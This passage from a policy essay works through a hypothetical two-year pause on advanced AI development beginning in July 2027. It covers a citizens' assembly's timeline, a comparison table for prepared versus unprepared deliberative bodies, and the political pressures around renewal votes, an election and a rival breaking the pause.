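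This kind of exit condition would be hardest to defend if the safety work finished first. Suppose engineers and inspectors declared after fourteen months that the next generation of AI was safe to build, while a citizens' assembly still had ten months to go. Patients and investors would ask why they had to wait for a philosophical discussion, and many legislators would side with them. The condition would probably survive only if the public had already accepted that safety was not the sole purpose of the pause.

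### A two-year calendar

To see how these protections might work together over time, suppose a two-year pause began on 1 July 2027. Given Trump's views, that would take a large change of mind on his part or a veto-proof majority in Congress, but the dates are useful because they put the next presidential election in the pause's seventeenth month. The table compares a country that has a deliberative body ready to start with one that has to create it.

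| Months | Dates | With a body ready to start | Starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | July–September 2027 | Members hear evidence | Legislators argue over money and control |
| 4–9 | October 2027–March 2028 | Members deliberate and publish findings | Organisers recruit members and prepare briefings |
| 10–12 | April–June 2028 | The government answers; legislators vote on renewal | Members start meeting; legislators vote on renewal without findings |
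| 13–18 | July–December 2028 | A separate group tests the findings; officials draft rules | Members deliberate during an election campaign, then publish |
| 19–24 | January–June 2029 | A new president and Congress decide with draft rules to hand | The government answers, with little time to write rules |

If the prepared body met for one weekend a month, it would have nine weekends before it published, compared with the five the Irish assembly spent on abortion. If public attention halved every six months, about 35% would remain when the prepared body published in March 2028, compared with 12.5% if the findings came out that December. Starting earlier would also allow a separate group to consider the same questions, which would show whether the findings depended on who took part.

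Even the prepared body would face trouble at several points:

- In the first three months, officials busy with security might refuse to give evidence or lend it staff. The law would need to guarantee both in advance.
- Around March 2028, people who disliked the findings would attack the members and the organisers. Publishing the evidence would help, but members might need legal protection from harassment.
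- In June 2028, companies would concentrate their spending on the renewal vote, because one defeat would end the pause.
- In the autumn, candidates might turn the findings into party positions. Voters would then have a real choice, but people who had been open to the arguments might start defending whatever their party had said.
- In January 2029, a new president would take office who had not agreed to the pause. The duty to answer would need to bind that president too, which an ordinary law can do only until Congress changes it.

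A rival could also break the pause at any time. Legislators could require the government to publish its evidence before resuming AI work in an emergency, and to win a vote within sixty days to continue that work. This would discourage false alarms, but a government could classify the evidence, and few legislators would vote to stop again if they thought a rival was ahead.

If that happened in month eight, the renewal vote and the exit condition would probably lapse at once. A body with its own endowment could still finish deliberating and publish in month nine, but governments would be racing by then and least able to act on its findings.
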